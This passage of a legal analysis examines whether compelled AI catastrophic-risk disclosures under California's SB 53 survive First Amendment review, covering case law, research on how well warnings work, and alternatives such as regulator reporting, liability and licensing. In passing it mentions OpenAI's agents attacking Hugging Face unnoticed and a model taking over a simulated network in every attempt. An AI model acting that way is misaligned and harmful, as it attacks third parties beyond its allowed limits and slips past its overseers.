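SB 53 largely avoids the problem of rivals by requiring each developer to report its own findings. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection stresses that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only makes developers explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risk. A developer sets its own danger thresholds, chooses its own tests, and may conclude that the risk is negligible. This discretion makes the law easier to defend but less informative. The public summary covers only the assessments that the company's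 own framework calls for, so a skeptical company could write a thin framework and have little to summarize.

The committee's analysis compares the summaries with the history of tobacco companies, which concealed what they knew about lung cancer. The comparison supports requiring a company to publish its own research, but gives much less support to requiring it to print the state's conclusions.

Still, California chose the subject, so a developer that considers loss of control science fiction must explain how it approaches the possibility, under a heading that implies it is worth planning for. The Ninth Circuit blocked California's reports on risks to children in *NetChoice v. Bonta* even though companies could answer in their own words. California can distinguish that case because those companies had to decide which content harms children, a question on which people's values differ, while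 agreeing that 50 deaths are a harm requires no political position. Judge Milan Smith also left room for requirements to measure other kinds of risk.

The weapons category is closer to the reports he rejected, because the danger comes from information in the model's answers. Barthold's theory would strengthen the resemblance, because it treats a developer's choices about training data, alignment and guardrails as editorial choices. On that view, making a developer describe its guardrails is like making a newspaper editor explain what the paper refuses to print. The comparison has some force for a chatbot's refusals on political subjects, but little for most of the framework, which also covers how the company protects its computers from thieves and what it does after an accident.

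Challengers have a better argument when a law requires predictions. Deciding whether a risk is "foreseeable and material" requires a forecast, and the Ninth Circuit has already objected to California's climate risk reports as subjective forecasts on a contested subject. A developer could describe SB 53's risk summaries in nearly the same words. California would answer that the summaries accompany a product's release and concern that product's abilities, whereas the climate reports covered a company's whole future. That answer is reasonable for a summary of test results but weaker for an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is.

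The label "catastrophic risk" raises a smaller problem because, like "conflict free", it is a charged phrase that readers may not understand as the statute defines it. But SB 53 does not require a developer to say that its model poses a catastrophic risk. The developer can describe what it tested and what happened.

SB 53 gives developers less freedom to draw their own conclusions than it appears to. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, according to AGORA's copy, and excuses a statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that sincerely but unreasonably reported no danger could therefore face a $1 million penalty, though the attorney general would have to persuade a court that the opinion was unreasonable. Government may punish misleading commercial speech, so the rule is easy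 to defend when applied to a company that hides a failed test, but it would be much harder to defend if the company had published every result and drawn an unpopular conclusion.

Sokhansanj and Arnold's advice, published by the Institute for Law & AI, is consistent with this analysis. They urge legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments, tie disclosures to particular products, and avoid making companies adopt the government's framing of contested issues. They also suspect that judges distrust disclosures that make a product look harmful more than those that explain how it works. The test result does both, so there is reason to expect a challenge even if the sentence reporting it is accurate.

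By their standards, SB 53's list of release dates and intended uses is safe, and its summaries of test results are reasonably safe. The confidential summaries about internal use are the most vulnerable to a challenge because they call for judgments about models that may never go on sale. Sending them only to a regulator would not help California much if the Ninth Circuit regarded those judgments as opinions on a contested political question. A court can strike down one provision of SB 53 and keep the others, so California could lose those summaries and still require developers to publish their safety plans.

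## What strict scrutiny would demand, and what government could do instead

If a court applied strict scrutiny to a law that makes a developer publish a statement about the risks of its AI model, the state would have to prove that the statement serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would work. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, a case about age checks on pornographic websites, the Supreme Court (2025) counted only one speech law that had ever triggered strict scrutiny and passed, and called the test "fatal in fact absent truly extraordinary circumstances". A ban on judicial candidates personally asking for campaign money survived in 2015, but only four of the five justices in the majority thought strict scrutiny applied to it. A lawyer writing on The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) expected to cite the *Paxton* passage often when challenging content-based restrictions.

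The same opinion also helps states argue that strict scrutiny is the wrong test. The Court reasoned that strict scrutiny is too harsh to apply to traditional, widespread and generally accepted requirements, such as shops checking customers' ages before selling pornography, and it applied intermediate scrutiny to age checks online. A state could argue that AI warnings likewise extend the long practice of warning people about dangerous products. But the Court relied on minors having no right to see the material, which made the burden on adults incidental. A required risk statement, by contrast, directly dictates what a company says.

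### Whether the statement serves a compelling interest

Preventing mass deaths is plainly a compelling interest, but it is harder to explain how a published statement would prevent any. A warning on weedkiller protects the gardener who reads it, whereas a subscriber who learns that a chatbot could help someone build a biological weapon can't protect herself by canceling her subscription. The warning might also draw would-be attackers to the chatbot.

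The statement could still save lives indirectly. Business customers and insurers might insist on better safeguards, voters might demand regulation, or the developer might fix a problem rather than publish it. In *Clarifying Standards for Compelled Commercial Speech* (2016), Micah Berman, who teaches public health law at Ohio State University, gives an example of a company changing its products after a disclosure rule. Starbucks introduced a line of low-calorie drinks shortly after New York City required calorie counts on menus, presumably because of the rule.

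The state therefore has to prove both that the model is dangerous and that the statement would reduce the danger.

### Proof of danger in *Brown* and *Humanitarian Law Project*

In 2005 California banned the sale of violent video games to minors and required an "18" label on the packaging. The Supreme Court struck the law down in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). California admitted it could not show a direct causal link between the games and harm to minors. It asked the justices to accept the legislature's prediction, which rested on competing psychological studies.

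Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for five justices, refused. He wrote that a state must identify an "actual problem", and that because it "bears the risk of uncertainty, ambiguous proof will not suffice". Most of the studies showed only correlations. In one, children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore". California's main expert had testified that the effects were about as large as those of violence on television, and that Bugs Bunny cartoons produced them too. The state had not restricted cartoons, which made Scalia doubt that it was trying to solve the problem it described.

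Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts, agreed that the law was invalid but thought the majority too dismissive of legislators' worries about a new technology. He wasn't sure whether violent games differed from older media in a way that mattered constitutionally. Scalia replied that if a judge is unsure, the state has not satisfied strict scrutiny. Most forecasts of an AI catastrophe would fail that test, since a judge who read the conflicting estimates carefully would probably be unsure.

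A year earlier, the Supreme Court had accepted much less proof in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the one case it now counts as a law surviving strict scrutiny. A federal law made it a crime to give "material support", including training, to foreign groups the government had designated as terrorist. American activists wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) to settle disputes peacefully under international law and to petition the United Nations. Congress had found that any contribution to such a group helps its violence, and a State Department official supported the finding in an affidavit.

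The majority upheld the law as applied to this training. It reasoned that the PKK might negotiate only to buy time for new attacks, and that any help made the group look more legitimate. Three dissenters wanted specific evidence that the training would lead to terrorism. The majority called that "a dangerous requirement", because officials must often rely on "informed judgment rather than concrete evidence" in matters of national security. It said the government did not have to "conclusively link all the pieces in the puzzle" before acting to prevent an attack.

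The Court kept the decision narrow. It did not say that government could restrict people who speak independently of a terrorist group, even if their speech helps the group, or that Congress could extend the ban to domestic organizations. In 2025 it described the case as "an unusual application of strict scrutiny" that depended on deference to the executive in foreign affairs.

### Which decision a court would follow for AI

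A court reviewing a state's AI warning would probably follow *Brown*, because states do not conduct foreign policy and their legislators rarely see secret intelligence. A warning that a model "could cause mass deaths" would also rest on a claim that experts dispute, as California's case against video games did, though the psychologists in that case had experiments to argue about.

Congress would have a better chance, especially if it acted on intelligence that a hostile government or terrorist group was trying to use American models. The closest precedent is *TikTok v. Garland* (2024), in which the D.C. Circuit assumed that strict scrutiny applied and upheld a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app or lose access to the American market. Congress passed the law partly because China might secretly manipulate what users saw. The government predicted that ByteDance and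 TikTok "would try to comply" if China asked them to, but it also reported that the companies had already censored content outside China at China's request. The judges gave great weight to the years of work that Congress and successive presidents had done on the problem.

The precedent is weaker than it looks, because the Supreme Court upheld the same law under intermediate scrutiny in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). *DC Circuit Says the TikTok Ban Is Censorship, But Upholds It Anyway*, a Technology & Marketing Law Blog commentary on the appeals court's ruling, warned against giving up free speech now to prevent interference that might never happen.

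A post on the legal blog Balkinization (2010) observed that the Supreme Court is most willing to accept national security policies when the political branches have supported them for a long time and agree on the facts. Those branches don't yet agree about AI, and President Trump's executive order of December 2025 favors minimal regulation. Even a unanimous Congress would be asking the Court to go beyond *Humanitarian Law Project*, which concerned a ban on helping terrorists. It is much less obvious that a warning reduces danger than that a ban on help reduces help.

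The evidence for some AI risks would satisfy even a judge who followed *Brown*. A model that takes over a test network in every attempt has demonstrated that ability, and the attack on Hugging Face was an actual problem. A state that required developers to report such results would still have to show that publishing them helps.

### Experiments on whether warnings work

The best evidence comes from cigarettes. In a 2016 trial in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Noel Brewer and colleagues labeled the packs of 2,149 adult smokers in California and North Carolina for four weeks. They randomly assigned each smoker to get either a text warning on the side of the pack or a picture warning on the top half of the front and back. During the trial, 40% of the picture group tried to quit, compared with 34% of the text group. At the end, 5.7% of the picture group and 3.8% of the text group had not smoked for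 at least a week.

Both groups in the trial saw a warning, so it shows that design matters but not how much good a warning does compared with none. A later analysis by the same team found that the pictures hardly changed what smokers believed about the harms, and worked mainly by attracting attention, provoking emotion, and making smokers think and talk about the danger. Companies could cite this as proof that picture warnings persuade people without informing them. The law professor Ellen Goodman has an answer in the abstract of her article, which appears in Public Citizen's *Visual Gut Punch*. She argues that warnings nearly always express a value along with a fact, and that an emotional message does not bypass reason. In her view, a warning raises a constitutional problem if the value is controversial or the label burdens the company too heavily, not because it is emotionally powerful.

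Warnings on sugary drinks have smaller effects. In a 2020 meta-analysis in *PLOS Medicine*, Anna Grummon and Marissa Hall combined 23 experiments with 16,241 participants. They measured effects in standard deviations, a scale on which researchers conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. The warnings made people think considerably more about the drinks' health effects (0.65) but only slightly reduced how much they bought or drank (0.18). People's estimates of their chance of disease rose by just 0.15, so there is little sign that the warnings caused panic.

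Other labels have had less effect. According to Berman, almost all studies of the warning on American alcohol found little or no effect on drinking, and New York teenagers did not measurably change what they ate when restaurants posted calorie counts. Many patients who read poorly misunderstood drug warnings written at a first-grade reading level. Some people react to a warning by doing the opposite. Berman supports warning laws, but he thinks officials should test each warning and combine it with other measures. He does not think the First Amendment should require the tests.

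Research on California's Proposition 65 gives more support to the claim that warnings mislead. In the late 1980s the economist W. Kip Viscusi found that people who read the law's cancer warning took it to mean a far larger risk than one case in 100,000, the level at which businesses must start to warn. In 2016 he, Lisa Robinson and Richard Zeckhauser argued that people learn to ignore warnings that use the same words for large and trivial dangers. Because the Proposition 65 warning doesn't include the size of the risk, some readers are too frightened and others not frightened enough.

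Yet Proposition 65 may protect people who never read the warnings. Researchers at the Silent Spring Institute and the University of California, Berkeley interviewed people at 32 companies for a study published in 2025, and most said the law had led them to remove chemicals from products. Companies have reason to exaggerate how much they changed, and interviews are weaker evidence than an experiment. Still, an AI developer might improve a model to avoid an embarrassing disclosure, and tests that measure only readers' reactions would miss that benefit.

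Experiments on AI have mostly tested labels about accuracy or authorship, which are much simpler than warnings of catastrophe. Mahjabin Nahar and colleagues (2024) showed 419 people answers that were true, slightly false or badly false. A warning that the answers might be inaccurate helped people notice the false ones without significantly reducing their trust in the true ones. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy and told some of them that an AI had written the text. More than nine in ten of those who received an authorship label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how persuasive the arguments were.

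These results suggest that a warning works best when it concerns something the reader can act on immediately, such as whether to believe the answer on the screen. They do not support a general claim that warnings confuse people. Like the Proposition 65 warning, "This model could cause mass deaths" gives no idea of how likely the harm is. "This model took over a simulated network in 12 of 12 attempts" includes a number, but a reader might mistake it for the model's success rate against real companies. If strict scrutiny applies, a legislature would be reckless to pass the law without first testing the wording on a few hundred people.

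### Whether government could say it instead

Under strict scrutiny, a state loses if a less restrictive alternative would work well enough. In the TikTok case, the D.C. Circuit asked whether such alternatives would achieve the government's goals "equally or almost equally effectively". Berman thinks such tests are poorly suited to warnings. A judge can ask whether a ban covers too much speech, but it is hard to know how much warning is too much, since larger warnings usually work better.

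The first alternative that opponents of warning laws usually propose is government speech, in which the government publishes a message in its own name. The First Amendment does not restrict such speech, so a state could publish a forecast of catastrophe that it could not make a developer print. The state could also compare every model on the market, revise its message when new ones appear, and reach people who don't use AI.

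A state could pay for its own warnings by charging AI developers a fee. In *Johanns v. Livestock Marketing Association* (2005), the Supreme Court let the government pay for its own advertising with a fee on cattle producers, some of whom disliked the message. As Adler explains, companies have no First Amendment right to avoid funding government speech, although they may have a right to avoid funding a private message. The law professor Stephen Sugarman would go further and treat a label clearly marked as the government's as government speech, exempt from First Amendment review. Adler disagrees, because the driver in *Wooley* won even though the motto was the state's message.

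Public campaigns can change behavior. In 2012 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran national advertisements in which former smokers described their illnesses. In a *Lancet* study of 3,051 smokers, the share who had recently tried to quit rose from 31.1% before the three-month campaign to 34.8% afterward. That 3.7-point rise is not far from the six-point difference in the trial of picture warnings. The comparison is rough, because the study had no control group and something else may have caused part of the increase. Even so, the result weakens the claim that only a warning on the product can work.

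A company's own statement has two advantages over an advertisement. It can reach customers just as they decide whether to buy or use a model, although timing matters more for a smoker holding a pack than for someone worried about biological weapons. It is also more credible when it admits something against the company's interest. Government can gain some of that credibility by quoting what developers have already published, such as OpenAI's "Critical" rating of GPT-6 Astra.

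A court might also decide that voluntary disclosure is enough. In *Brown*, Scalia relied on the games industry's own age ratings. Federal regulators had found that the industry did better than film and music companies at keeping adult material from children. About 20% of those under 17 could still buy games rated for older players, but he thought that filling the remaining "modest gap" was not a compelling interest. AI developers who publish safety reports could make the same argument, as long as they all keep publishing them.

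Adler suggests that government can improve voluntary claims by defining the terms, as it has done for "organic" food. An agency could specify which tests a model must pass before its developer may advertise it as "tested for hacking". This would make honest claims easier to compare without forcing anyone to speak, but the public would learn nothing from it about a developer that made no claim.

### What only the developer knows

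Government can inform the public only about what it knows, and developers know much more about their models than it does. They have test results and records of training, failed experiments and accidents, and they may be using powerful models that nobody outside the company has seen.

Government could instead have companies report to a regulator, which would then inform the public. Adler's example is the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal program under which companies report their releases of certain chemicals and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures in a database. Companies don't have to put anything on their products, but they have a reason to cut their releases so that they have less to report. The figures can mislead because, as the EPA itself cautions, the amount of a chemical a factory releases does not show how much of it reaches people. An AI agency could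 publish test results in the same way and add context that would not fit on a company's label.

Government could instead require developers to report test results to an agency, which would publish them and draw its own conclusions. This is the strongest alternative to a scripted warning because it gives the public better information and doesn't make the company state the government's conclusion. It is a weaker argument against a law requiring developers to publish test results themselves, since they disclose the same facts either way and the main difference is whose website carries them. A developer could also object to reporting opinions to an agency, because the Ninth Circuit protected companies from having to do that in the 2024 case about risks to children.

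Outside testing addresses a different weakness, that a developer may be dishonest or wrong about its own model. OpenAI did not notice its agents' attack on Hugging Face while it was happening, so a law requiring it to disclose what it knew would not have revealed the attack that day. An independent laboratory might find problems the company missed, and customers have more reason to trust the laboratory's results than the company's own.

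But outsiders depend on the developer for access. No laboratory can test a private model with its safeguards off unless the company cooperates or the law requires it to. The investigators who studied the Hugging Face attack had to read the agents' transcripts at OpenAI. Testers also see a model's behavior only under limited conditions, while the company may know about failures in millions of ordinary conversations. Testing and disclosure therefore work better together, which makes it harder for a developer to argue that testing can fully replace disclosure.

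A developer knows more about its model than the government does, which justifies making it disclose facts but not making it repeat the government's conclusions. For example, a developer may know exactly how often its model helped with a dangerous request, but it has no private record of past AI catastrophes that it could use to calculate the chance of a future one.

### Liability, taxes and bans

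Liability gives a company a reason to use everything it knows to prevent harm, including things a regulator wouldn't think to ask about. It also compensates victims, which warnings don't. But compensation comes only after the harm, and the damage from a catastrophe could far exceed a developer's assets. A company that might go bankrupt at $50 billion in damages has little financial reason to prevent another $500 billion.

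Required warnings can also weaken liability. Berman notes that cigarette warnings arguably harmed public health by protecting tobacco companies from lawsuits. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the federal labeling law blocked some claims that the companies had failed to warn smokers adequately. A legislature that wants to require an AI warning and still allow lawsuits should say in the law that printing the warning is no defense.

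The Washington Legal Foundation argues in its brief against Texas's food warnings that the state could instead tax the ingredients or even prohibit them, because neither measure would infringe a company's right not to speak. It adds that such measures may be hard to pass, but that political difficulty does not excuse a law compelling speech.

A tax makes a risky product more expensive for everyone, including people who would ignore a label, and the revenue could pay for safety research. But customers don't learn from the tax why the price rose. A tax works best when officials can measure what they want to discourage. They can weigh a food dye, but a tax on computing power would be as high for a harmless weather model as for a dangerous model of the same size. If a model's output is protected speech, a special tax on AI could also face a First Amendment challenge. In 1983 the Supreme Court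 struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that large newspapers used.

A ban or a licensing rule can stop a dangerous model whether or not anyone reads a warning. In *Governing AI R&D* (2025), Alex Mark and Aaron Scher examine a system in which developers would need government approval to train or release certain models, much as drug makers need it to sell a drug. They also consider making some AI research secret, as Congress did with nuclear research. Both measures would do far more than a warning to prevent a catastrophe, if officials could identify the right models and findings. But if the predicted danger weren't real, they would also do far more damage than an unnecessary warning, because the public would lose a useful product.

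These measures would also raise First Amendment problems. Mark and Scher think courts would probably allow a licensing system with proper procedures, partly because the numerical weights that make up a trained model may not be protected speech. But they expect courts to treat secrecy rules for research as a classic prior restraint, an order that blocks speech before it happens. The government would have to show a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat, which is at least as hard to prove as the danger behind a warning. The foundation's argument that government can simply ban what it fears therefore works much better for food dyes than for AI.

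### Whether blocking labels leads to heavier regulation

Alan Chen has argued that companies that defeat a warning requirement may get a harsher law in its place. Supreme Court decisions support him, because the Court has repeatedly recommended disclosure as a milder option than an advertising ban. In *Central Hudson*, it suggested that New York could require electricity advertisements to include information about efficiency instead of banning them. In *Thompson v. Western States Medical Center* (2002), it struck down a ban on advertising drugs that pharmacists mix for individual patients. The Court wrote that the government could have required a label stating that the drug had not undergone federal testing. It therefore seems perverse to treat a ban on the product as a less restrictive alternative to a label.

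Defenders of strict scrutiny can answer that the First Amendment protects speech, not commercial freedom in general. Banning a weedkiller costs its maker more than requiring a warning label, but it does not force the maker to say anything. Defenders can add that a ban is harder to pass, so legislators will attempt one only with good evidence. If so, many poorly supported warnings would disappear, and nothing harsher would replace them.

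That answer is persuasive for warnings about trivial or doubtful risks. But the pressure for heavier controls on frontier AI comes mainly from fear of catastrophe, and a lost lawsuit over a label would probably add little to it. Mark and Scher's case for licensing does not rely on the failure of warnings. They point out that the United States created its aviation regulator only after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, and they argue that acting only after an AI disaster could be too late.

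Chen's objection is stronger when a company asks a court to block disclosure of facts. Legislators deciding whether to license AI models need to know what the models can do, how often safeguards fail and what has already gone wrong. If developers could keep that information to themselves, legislators would have to choose between doing nothing and imposing controls on models they don't understand. A court that blocked only the sentence "this model could cause mass deaths" would not put them in that position, because the sentence contains no information they lack.
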